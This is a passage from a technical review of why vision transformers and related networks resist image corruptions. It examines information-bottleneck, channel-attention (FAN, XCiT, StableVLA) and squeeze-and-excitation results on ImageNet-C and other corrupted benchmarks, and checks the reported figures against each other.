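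The improvements on ImageNet may not come from compression, because the method also injects noise, which might improve robustness in some other way. Lee, Arnab and colleagues provide a control in *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021). They added the bottleneck to SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by matching two distorted views of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-50.

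| Version | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SimCLR | 69.0% | 32.9% |
| Random representation, no compression penalty | 69.7% | 35.8% |
| With the best compression penalty | 70.2% | 36.7% |
| With a stronger penalty | 69.7% | 36.4% |

About three quarters of the gain on corrupted images came from making the representation random, without any explicit penalty. This doesn't fully separate the effect of noise from that of compression, because the vectors have a fixed length and adding randomness already limits how much information they can carry. A stronger penalty made training collapse.

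Lee and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the problem of corruptions missing from the training data. Their penalty makes a network represent two views of an image similarly, which should make it respond more smoothly to small changes near the training images. If a mild corruption resembles one of those changes, the network may be robust to it without training on it. They are clear that this isn't guaranteed, since their argument concerns a lower bound on the network's sensitivity and a guarantee would need an upper bound. The argument also concerns small changes, and heavy fog changes an image a lot.

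Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a closer approximation to the information bottleneck than an earlier method, but *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that this holds only under certain conditions.

I find the ImageNet-C results reasonably good evidence that a deliberate bottleneck can improve corruption robustness.

However, these experiments used only ResNets, and the bottleneck acted on a single vector for the whole image. They don't show that self-attention compresses its tokens, or that such compression would have the same benefit.

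### Limiting what attention can transmit

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) put a separate bottleneck after each of the 36 attention heads in ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 blocks of three heads each. The bottlenecks sit where attention writes to the tokens, and Murphy added a penalty for the information that passed through them. Since patches exchange information only through attention, a high penalty forces the network to process each patch almost independently.

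On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network with no attention reached 69.2% accuracy and an unmodified network reached 78.2%. Between these extremes, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the information transmitted.

With a very high penalty, only one head stayed active. It seemed to signal that similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image. When Murphy pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 and then 64 other positions, the head's response grew steadily. All three training runs produced an active head that appeared to respond to repetition. This fits the idea of grouping by similarity, since the most useful information per bit was apparently that a patch belonged to a repeated pattern.

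Murphy measured accuracy only on clean images. Even the network without attention averages its patches at the end, which could remove some noise. If testing the same networks on ImageNet-C showed that this one kept as much of its accuracy under noise as the full transformer, then removing the noise would not require communication between patches.

### Sparse rate reduction

A different account of compression avoids infinite information by storing tokens only to a chosen precision. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) developed it in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, which introduced a transformer called CRATE. For n tokens of length d, stored to precision ε, the coding rate is

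R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ)

This approximates the storage needed per token. CRATE aims to maximize

R(Z) − Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ‖Z‖₀

where each Uₖ is a learned matrix that selects a few directions, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. The objective favours tokens that are diverse overall, simple within each set of directions, and sparse. Yu and colleagues derive an attention-like layer as an approximate step towards reducing the middle term, and a second layer that makes the tokens sparse.

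Noise increases the middle term far more than fog does. Suppose independent noise doubles the determinant's factor in each of 100 directions, from 1 to 2. This adds 50 bits per token. A shift with the same total strength, but in a single direction that all tokens share, multiplies one factor by 101 and adds only 3.3 bits. Compression therefore saves far more bits by removing the noise than by removing the fog.

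There is also a problem with the sign of the attention step. For one direction of strength s, the rate is ½ log(1 + s²), in suitable units. When s is small, a gradient step of size κ that reduces it gives approximately

s − κs + κs³

The κs³ term corresponds to attention and makes s larger. The −κs term produces the compression by shrinking the token. A layer that adds attention to an unshrunk token therefore raises the rate instead of lowering it as it should.

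In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024), Hu, Zou and Xu questioned whether CRATE optimizes its objective and derived alternative versions. They still found that the objective correlated with generalization better than several other measures did. They measured generalization on ordinary test images, so the result doesn't settle whether compression removes corruption.

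In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) model tokens as points near a few low-dimensional subspaces, with random noise added, and prove that each attention layer improves the signal-to-noise ratio. This supports the idea that attention can remove noise, but the proof assumes random disturbances to the tokens, so it doesn't cover fog that shifts every token in the same way.

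### Noise should improve more than fog

The difference between noise and fog leads to a prediction that published scores can test. Averaging cancels independent noise, but if fog replaces a fraction t of each token's signal sᵢ with the same grey vector a, then

xᵢ = (1 − t)sᵢ + ta

and the average still contains the fraction t of grey. A loss of contrast also affects all patches together. Averaging within groups should therefore help much more against noise than against fog or low contrast.

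The fog in ImageNet-C varies across the image, though neighbouring patches share most of it, and normalization layers can undo part of a contrast change. Despite these complications, if grouping is the main reason for a network's advantage, the gains should be largest for noise.

The table gives accuracy gains in percentage points for three comparisons. The first two use scores from Zhou and colleagues, and the third uses Fischer and Alemi's scores for ResNet-50 without AutoAugment.

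| Images | ResNet-50 to DeiT-S | DeiT-S to FAN-S-ViT | ResNet-50 to ResNet-50 with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.0 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Shot noise | 13.7 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Impulse noise | 18.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Fog | 7.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Low contrast | 12.0 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Snow | 16.6 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Frost | 18.4 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

FAN-S-ViT doesn't fit the prediction. It made 11% fewer errors than DeiT-S on Gaussian noise (62.1% accuracy against 57.2%), 18% fewer in fog (68.2% against 61.1%) and 20% fewer at low contrast (70.9% against 63.7%). On clean images it made 13% to 15% fewer, depending on which of its two reported accuracies one uses. So its proportional advantage is no larger on Gaussian noise than on clean images.

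The step from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S fits better, because the gains on noise are about twice the gain on fog. But a low-pass filter would also help more with noise than with fog. In addition, the gain on low contrast was almost as large as the gain on shot noise, and the gain on frost was the largest of all. Frost and snow cover parts of the image, so attention might help by ignoring the covered patches instead of averaging over them, which would not require grouping.

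The bottleneck-trained ResNet-50 shows the predicted pattern most clearly, gaining nearly 8 points on each kind of noise but less than 5 in fog and at low contrast. It has no self-attention or token groups, so larger gains on noise aren't enough to show that grouping is the cause.

Individual entries in the detailed table from Zhou and colleagues may be unreliable. The table has two rows for DeiT-B with different scores, and some rows for smaller networks appear to have values in the wrong columns. FAN-S-ViT also gains only 0.5 points on frost, which is far out of line with its other gains. A cleaner test would shift the brightness of patches together in one condition and independently in another, by the same typical amount in both. If averaging within groups protects a network, stronger grouping should help mainly against the independent shifts.

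## Channel attention in Fully Attentional Networks

Each attention head writes its results to its own set of channels, and a later step combines them. In an ordinary vision transformer, this is mostly done by the MLP, which uses the same weights for every image and processes each token separately. Zhou and colleagues consider this a weakness. They regard the heads as a mixture of information bottlenecks and think some heads capture more important information than others. For example, one head might respond to the dog in a photograph and another to the grass.

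They wanted a step that reweights the channels for each image and judges every channel by its values at all patches. FAN adds such a step, called channel attention, after self-attention. (Although 32 channels per head was the best compromise in their experiment with heads, the FAN models use more. FAN-S divides 384 channels among 8 heads, or 48 each.)

### Comparing channels instead of tokens

Let Z be the table of tokens that comes out of self-attention, with d rows for the channels and n columns for the patches. Channel self-attention computes

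CA(Z) = softmax((W′_Q Z)(W′_K Z)ᵀ / √n) · MLP(Z)

This formula compares rows of the table, whereas ordinary self-attention compares columns. The product inside the softmax has one score for each pair of channels, and the score is high when both channels respond at the same patches. Each new channel is a weighted average of the MLP's output channels, with the same weights at every patch.

Suppose an image has two dog patches followed by two sky patches. Channels A and B both have the values (1, 1, −1, −1), so they separate dog from sky. Channel C has the values (1, −1, 1, −1), which don't separate the two. If the learned matrices leave Z unchanged, channel A scores 2 with itself, 2 with B and 0 with C. Its weights are then 0.47 for itself, 0.47 for B and 0.06 for C. Channel C's weights are 0.79 for itself and 0.11 for each of the others.

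Zhou and colleagues expect this operation to combine strongly correlated channels and isolate outliers, which should help filter out irrelevant information. Channels A and B combine in the example, but isolating channel C doesn't remove it. The weights in a row must add up to one, so a channel that matches no other mostly keeps its own content.

Fog causes a different problem because it can raise the score between unrelated channels. In an image with 196 patches, two unrelated channels whose values average zero would have a score near zero. If fog adds 0.5 to both channels at every patch, their score rises to 196 × 0.5² / 14 = 3.5. This makes the weight between them about 33 times larger before the softmax divides by the total, so the operation would combine the two channels because of the fog. Normalization layers and the learned matrices could reduce this effect, but the formula itself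 does not distinguish a correlation caused by an object from one caused by the weather.

### The debt to XCiT

The formula builds on the work of El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *XCiT*, who introduced attention between channels to save computation, not to make networks robust. In the notation used above, their version is

XCA = softmax(Q̂K̂ᵀ / τ) · V

The hats mean that each channel's n values are rescaled to unit length, and τ is a learned temperature. Without this rescaling, training failed at the standard settings, although El-Nouby and colleagues could make it converge by adjusting those settings.

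FAN's formula has no such rescaling, which can make the softmax very sharp. With 196 patches and channel values of variance 1, two perfectly correlated channels score 14 and two channels with a correlation of 0.5 score 7, so the first pair gets about 1,100 times the weight of the second. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' criticism of their own formula, that the softmax lets only some of the channels contribute.

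For n tokens and d channels, the computation in ordinary self-attention grows as n²d. XCiT splits the channels into h heads and compares them only within each head, so its computation grows as nd²/h. A 384×384 image with 8×8 patches has 2,304 tokens, nearly 12 times the usual 196. Ordinary self-attention then needs about 138 times as much computation, while XCiT's version needs only about 12 times as much.

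The saving disappears when the image is small and the network has many channels. For FAN-S, a table of all channel pairs has 384² = 147,456 entries, almost four times as many as a table of all token pairs. The problem is worse in networks that add channels in their later stages, as many modern designs do.

El-Nouby and colleagues also point out that ZᵀZ, the table of similarities between tokens, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZZᵀ, the table of similarities between channels. In the earlier example with three identical tokens and a fourth at right angles, two channels are enough to describe the tokens, one with the values (1, 1, 1, 0) and the other with (0, 0, 0, 1). The table of similarities between these channels has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are again 3 and 1. The falling eigenvalue count in the Gaussian noise experiment therefore applies equally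 to the channels and the tokens. It might mean that many channels had come to carry the same information.

XCiT's robustness is hard to explain by grouping because the model replaces self-attention between patches with channel attention. Patches otherwise exchange information through small convolutions, and a few layers at the end use attention to combine the patches into a summary of the image.

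Removing the channel attention lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 75.9%, while removing the small convolutions lowered it only to 80.8%. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, XCiT-S12 has an mCE of 51.5, FAN-S with channel self-attention has 51.4, and the baseline, an ordinary transformer, has 56.2.

XCiT has no self-attention between patches, yet it can match a network that has both patch and channel attention. It multiplies every token by the same matrix, which depends on the image. This can combine channels within a patch, but it can't average noise across patches, such as those showing a dog's ear and its back. The comparison is limited because XCiT also uses convolutions to encode its patches and trained for 400 epochs instead of 300.

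### The efficient version

Zhou and colleagues replaced the large table of channel pairs with one comparison per channel. They average Z over its channels to get a token prototype Z̄, which contains a single number for each patch. Their efficient channel attention (ECA) is

ECA(Z) = sigmoid((W′_Q σ(Z)) σ(Z̄)ᵀ / √n) ⊙ MLP(Z)

Here σ is a softmax over the patches, which turns each channel into positive weights that are largest where the channel is strongest. The product measures how much this pattern overlaps with the average pattern. The sigmoid turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each channel of the MLP's output by its number.

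A sigmoid computes each channel's weight separately, while a softmax lowers the other channels' weights when one rises. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the sigmoid better suited to channels.

The closest relative of this design is squeeze-and-excitation (SE), which also computes one weight per channel. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) writes it as

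w = sigmoid(Θ₂ ReLU(Θ₁ z))

where z contains the average of each channel over the image, Θ₁ and Θ₂ are learned matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. (In that paper, as in much of the literature, "ECA" means a different module, which computes the weights with a small convolution along the list of channel averages.)

SE ignores where a channel responds. With two dog patches followed by two sky patches, the channels (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both average 0.5, so SE gets the same value for each. ECA can distinguish them if the prototype is (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), because the first channel overlaps more with the prototype. If W′_Q leaves its input unchanged, the two channels get weights of 0.535 and 0.527.

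The two weights are close together, and more patches would bring them closer. The overlap between two softmax patterns is at most 1, and with 196 patches the formula divides it by 14, so the sigmoid gives a weight between 0.500 and 0.518 for any image. The learned matrix could widen this range, but to produce a weight of 0.9 it would have to turn the overlaps into a sum of about 31. If the networks use the formula as printed, ECA may do little more than halve every channel. Plotting the weights of a trained FAN for a few hundred images would show whether it selects channels.

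### Squeeze-and-excitation does as well as channel self-attention

Zhou and colleagues compared the three kinds of channel attention in a network about the size of ViT-S*, their 12-block transformer trained with a modern recipe.

| Network | GPU memory | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S*, no channel attention | – | 79.9% | 58.0% | 56.2 |
| With channel self-attention | 235M | 81.3% | 61.7% | 51.4 |
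| With SE | 126M | 81.2% | 62.0% | 50.0 |
| With ECA | 127M | 82.5% | 64.6% | 47.7 |

Channel self-attention raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points. Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) raised it by 4.0 points with about half the memory, and its mean corruption error (mCE) was 1.4 points lower. The difference is small enough to be chance, but SE did no worse.

These results weaken the explanation that channel self-attention helps by finding which channels vary together and separating the outliers. SE matched the whole benefit using only one average per channel, without comparing the spatial patterns of any two channels. ECA, the best of the three, doesn't compute the table of channel pairs either.

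ECA made 6.8% fewer errors than SE on corrupted images and 6.9% fewer on clean ones, so it appears to be a better classifier in general, with no special protection against corruption. Its lead over SE therefore doesn't seem to support the other half of the argument, that a channel's weight should depend on where it responds. Adding SE to the baseline reduced errors by 9.5% on corrupted images and 6.5% on clean ones, so SE does seem to add some robustness. These comparisons assume that nothing else changed between the rows, but FAN differs from its baselines in more than attention.

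Channel attention also helps Swin-T, which has only local self-attention. With FAN blocks, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.4% to 59.4% and its mCE fell from 59.6 to 54.5. (Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy gain as 5%, but it is 4.0 points in their table.) They suggest that local windows hinder grouping across the image and that the FAN block compensates. But ConvNeXt-T also gained 1.7 points, so a simpler reading is that channel attention helps whether or not the tokens can form large groups.

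### Benchmark results

The main FAN models come in four sizes. The "ViT" versions use FAN blocks throughout, and the "Hybrid" versions use ConvNeXt's convolutional blocks in their first two stages. Zhou and colleagues chose the hybrid design because token clusters appeared mainly in the later blocks, which suggested that the earlier ones extract local patterns.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
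|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-T-ViT | 7M | 79.2% | 57.5% | – |
| FAN-S-ViT | 28M | 82.9% | 64.5% | 47.7 |
| FAN-B-ViT | 54M | 83.6% | 67.0% | 44.4 |
| FAN-L-ViT | 81M | 83.9% | 67.7% | 43.3 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 77M | 84.3% | 68.3% | 43.0 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid, pretrained on ImageNet-22K | 77M | 86.5% | 73.6% | 35.8 |

The smallest model nearly matched DeiT-S, which has three times as many parameters and scored 58.1% on corrupted images. Pretraining on ImageNet-22K, a larger labelled collection, lowered the mCE of FAN-L-Hybrid by 7.2 points. ConvNeXt-B with the same kind of pretraining had a higher mCE of 43.1, at a similar clean accuracy of 86.8%.

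The paper's abstract reports 87.1% clean accuracy and an mCE of 35.8, which come from two different versions of the best model. The version with an mCE of 35.8 has 86.5% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on larger images raised clean accuracy to 87.1% but slightly worsened mCE, to 36.0.

The two designs differ in which corruptions they handle best:

| Accuracy, ViT → Hybrid | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
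|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-S | 62.1% → 65.6% | 68.2% → 66.1% | 70.9% → 67.5% |
| FAN-B | 66.0% → 67.6% | 70.9% → 69.8% | 72.9% → 70.8% |
| FAN-L | 66.8% → 70.1% | 71.5% → 71.3% | 72.5% → 72.4% |

At all three sizes, the hybrid, which replaces the early attention blocks with convolutions, did better on noise but no better on fog or low contrast. If grouping averages away noise, the networks with more attention should have done better on noise than the hybrid.

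This matters for the other two benchmarks, where most FAN results come from hybrids. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on clean images for each task, then tested them on corrupted ones. Cityscapes-C tests semantic segmentation of corrupted street scenes, again scored by overlap.

| Network | Encoder parameters | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-50 | 25M | 76.6% | 36.8% | 48.0% |
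| Swin-T | 28M | 78.1% | 47.3% | 60.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 79.0% | 54.4% | 68.9% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 24M | 81.0% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 26M | 81.5% | 66.4% | 81.5% |

SegFormer is another transformer, designed for segmentation, and it was the strongest earlier network in the comparison. FAN-S-Hybrid owes most of its lead to noise. With Gaussian noise, it scored 57.5% and SegFormer-B2 scored 23.8%. In fog the scores were 77.9% and 76.0%, and at low contrast FAN was slightly worse. (The detailed results give SegFormer-B2 an average of 55.8%, not 59.6%, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.)

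Averaging within groups predicts this pattern. But the hybrids' convolutional stages could also explain it, since they too help most against noise on ImageNet-C. Results for FAN-S-ViT on Cityscapes-C would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues don't report them.

On COCO-C, which tests object detection on corrupted images, FAN-S-Hybrid had a mean average precision of 35.5, compared with 29.3 for Swin-T and 26.9 for DeiT-S. FAN-S-Hybrid also outscored Swin-T on clean images, 49.1 to 46.0. It retained 72.3% of its clean score on the corrupted images, while Swin-T retained 63.7% and DeiT-S 67.3%. The largest FAN scored 42.0 on COCO-C after pretraining on ImageNet-22K.

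*Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) later improved FAN by training it with labels for individual patches. The method first trains a FAN to assign a class to each patch, using only whole-image labels. It then trains a new FAN on both the patch labels and the image labels. This lowered the mCE of FAN-L-Hybrid from 43.0 to 42.1 and that of FAN-B-Hybrid from 45.2 to 43.2.

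Training with patch labels is loosely related to stronger grouping because the labels push an object's tokens towards the same class. The source of the labels mattered less for the smallest student that Zhao and colleagues tested, FAN-S-Hybrid, which reached 46.8 with labels from a FAN and 46.9 with labels from a large convolutional network. For the two larger students, the FAN's labels were better by 1.7 and 1.1 points. The labels also raised clean accuracy in those two networks, so part of the improvement is general.

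### Deriving channel attention for StableVLA

The original FAN paper derives only token attention from the information bottleneck. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to channels and applies the result to robots. Daquan Zhou, the first author of the FAN paper, is a corresponding author of *StableVLA*. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. It contains an image encoder, a language model and, between them, a small network called a projector, which is usually a plain MLP. Fu and colleagues found signs that corrupted images do much of their damage in the projector.

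The derivation for channel attention repeats the clustering argument with each channel as a data point. A channel's location is the list of its values at all patches, and there are as many clusters as channels. This version corrects several errors in the original by multiplying by the cluster weight instead of its logarithm, dividing by the cluster size and summing over the correct side of the table. It still relies on the Gaussian approximation, and the clean image again disappears from the calculation.

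The derivation doesn't fully match Fu and colleagues' layer. The matrix that produces the queries mixes channels in the layer, but in the derivation it acts on patches, because a channel's location has one coordinate per patch. The softmax in the derivation also divides each channel among the clusters, while FAN's channel self-attention makes the weights sum to one over the channels being averaged. The result therefore doesn't provide the missing proof for FAN.

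Fu and colleagues then replace the softmax with a sigmoid by assuming that each channel can belong to any number of clusters, or to none. For one head with input X, which now has patches as rows, the layer computes

A = sigmoid(τ (XW_q)ᵀX)

Z = V A

where τ is a learned temperature and V is the output of a small MLP. They argue that a channel full of sensor noise will have little covariance with the useful channels, so its entries in A will be close to zero. But the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The derivation includes a learned threshold that could fix this, since a threshold of 4 would lower the value to 0.02, but the formula for the layer omits it. As printed, the layer closes a gate only when the score is clearly negative.

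The full adapter adds this layer to an ordinary MLP projector:

output = MLP(X) + tanh(λ) · Z

With λ at 0.3, channel attention is scaled by a factor of about 0.29. In most settings, Fu and colleagues also randomly dropped a pathway during training, forcing the network to sometimes rely on channel attention.

### StableVLA's results

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, divided into four suites. Fu and colleagues compared StableVLA with VLA-Adapter, the model whose projector they replaced, under 18 or 19 types of corruption. The table gives the share of tasks completed on clean images and on images with the most severe corruption.

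| Suite | VLA-Adapter, clean | VLA-Adapter, severity 5 | StableVLA, clean | StableVLA, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.2% | 82.0% |
| Object | 96.8% | 29.3% | 98.8% | 70.2% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 47.3% | 98.0% | 71.9% |
| Long | 94.4% | 26.2% | 93.6% | 45.3% |

These gains are large, and performance on clean images barely changed. StableVLA has 0.5 billion parameters, yet at this severity it beat OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion, in all four suites.

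The comparison between StableVLA and VLA-Adapter is not fully controlled. Fu and colleagues used the published checkpoints for VLA-Adapter but trained StableVLA themselves, with its own stage for aligning images and text and different settings for each suite.

On CALVIN, a second simulated benchmark, StableVLA lost almost all of its advantage over VLA-Adapter, which was retrained under identical configurations. At severity 5, StableVLA completed an average of 1.51 tasks out of five, and VLA-Adapter completed 1.44. StableVLA did better with Gaussian noise (0.60 against 0.29) but worse in fog (0.88 against 1.34).

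StableVLA and VLA-Adapter were also tested on a real robot in four tasks, with digital noise and blur, oil on the lens or a plastic cover over it. Averaged over the tasks, success fell by about 16 percentage points for StableVLA and 36 for VLA-Adapter. Each condition had only ten trials, so one trial changes a score by 10 points, but StableVLA's success fell less in all four tasks.

In an ablation on LIBERO, replacing the adapter's sigmoid with a softmax reduced its average score under corruption from 79.1% to 62.8%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that independent gates filter noise better. But the clean score also fell, from 96.6% to 89.6%, mostly because the softmax version scored only 72.2% on the Spatial suite. On CALVIN, the softmax version completed only 0.46 tasks even on clean images, compared with 4.17 for the full adapter. Much of the difference is therefore a general failure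 to learn the tasks.

In the Object suite, where the softmax version learned the tasks well, the two were equally robust at severity 5. The averages below for the two ablated versions come from their scores on individual corruptions.

| Object suite, severity 5 | VLA-Adapter | Channel attention without the MLP path | Full adapter, sigmoid | Full adapter, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 15.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
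| Impulse noise | 0.0% | 23.4% | 62.8% | 87.0% |
| Fog | 0.2% | 56.8% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| Low contrast | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78.6% | 4.2% |
| Average of 18 corruptions | 29.3% | 53.2% | 70.2% | 70.4% |

The softmax version did better than the sigmoid version on noise, which the sigmoid should suppress, but much worse at low contrast. Channel attention alone also did far worse on noise than the full adapter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that channel attention removes noise while the MLP path only preserves detail.

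None of the ablations, including the detailed results in the appendix, compares the adapter with an equally large projector of another kind. The adapter adds up to 10 million parameters, a second pathway and, in most settings, a form of dropout, and any of these might improve robustness without channel covariances. The ablations also don't test a version with SE, although SE had matched channel self-attention in FAN four years earlier. Putting an SE gate or a wider MLP in the same place, with the same alignment stage and pathway dropout, would test whether the covariances contribute anything.

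## Convolutional networks with channel attention and with no attention

Squeeze-and-excitation (SE), which matched channel self-attention inside FAN, was originally designed for convolutional networks. If adding SE to a ResNet-50 brings it close to a vision transformer on corrupted images, self-attention between patches can explain only part of the transformer's advantage. A convolutional network that matches the transformer without any attention would weaken the grouping explanation more. Experiments of both kinds exist, but their results are harder to compare than they seem.

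### The squeeze-and-excitation block

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes a block that lets a convolutional layer use information from the whole image to emphasize some channels over others. As in FAN, the block averages each channel over the image (the squeeze), uses two small layers (Θ₁ and Θ₂) and a sigmoid to turn the averages into one weight per channel (the excitation), and multiplies each channel by its weight at every position.

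To save parameters, the first layer reduces the number of values and the second restores it. With 256 channels and the usual reduction ratio of 16, Θ₁ turns 256 averages into 16 numbers, and Θ₂ turns those into 256 weights. Together they use 8,192 parameters, whereas a single 256 × 256 table would use 65,536. In ResNet-50, the blocks add about 2.5 million parameters (10%) but only 0.26% more computation.

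Suppose channel A responds to outlines and channel B to fine grain, and B averages 0.2 on a clean photograph and 2.0 on a noisy one. Suppose also that the funnel has a single unit that copies B's average, and that Θ₂ passes this value to A with a plus sign and to B with a minus sign. The weights for A and B are then 0.55 and 0.45 on the clean photograph, and 0.88 and 0.12 on the noisy one. The block therefore reduces the noise-induced increase in B's average from tenfold to 2.6-fold.

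So SE could plausibly protect a network from noise without grouping anything. It applies the same weight to a channel everywhere, so it can't average a dog's ear with its back and leave out the sky. It might make tokens more alike by shrinking a channel in which they differ, but that affects all pairs of tokens, whether or not they share an object. (Training on clean photographs doesn't specifically reward the weights in this example, so trained blocks may do something else.)

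### Adding SE to ResNet-50

Zhou and colleagues improved a ResNet-50 step by step and compared it with ViT-S*, their 12-block transformer. Each row except the last includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Retention | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.0% | 38.8% | 51% | 76.7 |
| With the DeiT recipe | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56% | 69.7 |
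| With SE | 79.8% | 50.1% | 63% | 63.1 |
| With strided convolution | 80.2% | 52.1% | 65% | 61.6 |
| ViT-S* | 79.9% | 58.0% | 73% | 56.2 |

The paper gives 46% for the retention in the second row, but 43.9/79.0 is 56%. Here a strided convolution replaced average pooling. It moves its filter several positions at a time, so the network learns how to combine values when it reduces resolution.

With the same training recipe, ResNet-50 is 14.1 points behind ViT-S*. Adding squeeze-and-excitation (SE) closes 6.2 points (44%) of this gap, and strided convolution closes another 2.0 (14%), leaving 5.9 (42%). Measured by mCE, SE closes 49% of the gap, and 40% remains after both changes.

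SE also reduced errors more on corrupted images (11%) than on clean ones (4%), so a general gain in accuracy doesn't explain the result. SE's extra parameters might explain some of it, and Zhou and colleagues did not test this by comparing SE with a slightly wider ResNet-50. They also added the changes in only one order, so SE's share of the improvement might differ if strided convolution were added first.

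The recipe raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.9 points for ViT-S and 5.1 points for ResNet-50. Because both networks improved, the gap between them narrowed only from 15.4 to 13.2 points. These figures are for ViT-S without its extra blocks. Distillation and pretraining on ImageNet-22K each raised the corrupted accuracy of ViT-S* by a further 1.6 or 1.7 points, but they also raised its clean accuracy, so retention barely changed.

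Zhou and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap of 5.9 points that the transformer's robustness "may come from" self-attention. But after the three changes to ResNet-50, the two networks still differ in patch size, block design and number of normalization layers, any of which could account for the gap.

### FAN blocks in ConvNeXt

Zhou and colleagues also report results for ConvNeXt-T with FAN blocks, which raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 60.8% on corrupted images and from 82.1% to 82.5% on clean images. The 1.7-point gain on corrupted images is less than half of what FAN blocks added to ViT-S* or Swin-T.

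This result may not test channel attention in a convolutional network. A FAN block normally also contains self-attention between tokens, and Zhou and colleagues discuss the result together with their hybrid, which has ConvNeXt stages followed by FAN blocks. But the small hybrid scored 64.7% in their main results, so the 60.8% must belong to another version. If that version included self-attention, adding both kinds of attention to ConvNeXt-T produced a smaller gain than adding SE to ResNet-50.

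One possible reason is that ConvNeXt-T had less room to improve. Its designers had already borrowed several features from transformers that matter for corruption robustness, including non-overlapping patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers.

### Matching DeiT-S with no attention

The most direct challenge to self-attention as the explanation comes from *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). Two of the four researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, had also worked on the 2021 study that credited the "self-attention-like" architecture. In the 2022 paper, the team added individual transformer features other than attention to ResNets.

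They trained the small networks with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept their computation close to that of DeiT-S. They started from four designs that use depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately:

- ResNet-DW keeps the bottleneck of ResNet-50, in which the middle of each block has fewer channels than its ends.
- Inverted-DW does the opposite and widens the middle of the block to four times as many channels.
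- Up-Inverted-DW is the same, but with the depth-wise convolution moved to the start of the block, as in ConvNeXt.
- Down-Inverted-DW has it at the end.

These networks had about the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S (79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8%), but their error on corrupted images was 5 to 7 points higher. Wang and colleagues then made three changes.

They replaced the start of the network, or stem, with the non-overlapping patches of a vision transformer. In an ordinary ResNet, the stem is an overlapping 7 × 7 convolution followed by pooling.

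They also enlarged the depth-wise filters from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 in most designs, and to 7 × 7 in Inverted-DW, where larger filters could make training unstable. They kept one activation layer and one normalization layer in each block, instead of three of each.

The table gives the error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. DeiT-S scored 42.8 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 51.2.

| Design | Start | 16-pixel patches only | Larger filters and fewer layers, no patches | All three changes |
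|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 50.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| Inverted-DW | 47.7 | 42.5 | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| Up-Inverted-DW | 47.9 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| Down-Inverted-DW | 49.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 41.6 |

With all three changes, every design did slightly better than DeiT-S, averaging between 41.2 and 41.9 over three training runs each, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6. But Wang and colleagues seem to have run DeiT-S only once, and they chose filter sizes and layer positions partly by looking at results on these benchmarks, which favours their own networks. It is therefore safer to conclude that the convolutional networks matched the transformer than that they beat it.

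Patches alone were enough for Inverted-DW. (A second table gives this network 42.9 instead of 42.5, which doesn't change the comparison.) Its block design accounts for 3.5 of the 8.4 points between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and the patches for another 5.2. The patches improved accuracy on degraded photographs but lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 77.9%. The network's retention was 74%, compared with 72% for DeiT-S.

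Patches are not the only route, however. Up-Inverted-DW reached 42.9 with larger filters and fewer layers alone, and its clean accuracy was 81.4%.

### Why patches might help

Three of the four designs did about a point worse with 4-pixel patches than with the ordinary stem. All four improved by 1.6 to 2.8 points with 8-pixel patches and by 4.0 to 5.8 points with 16-pixel patches.

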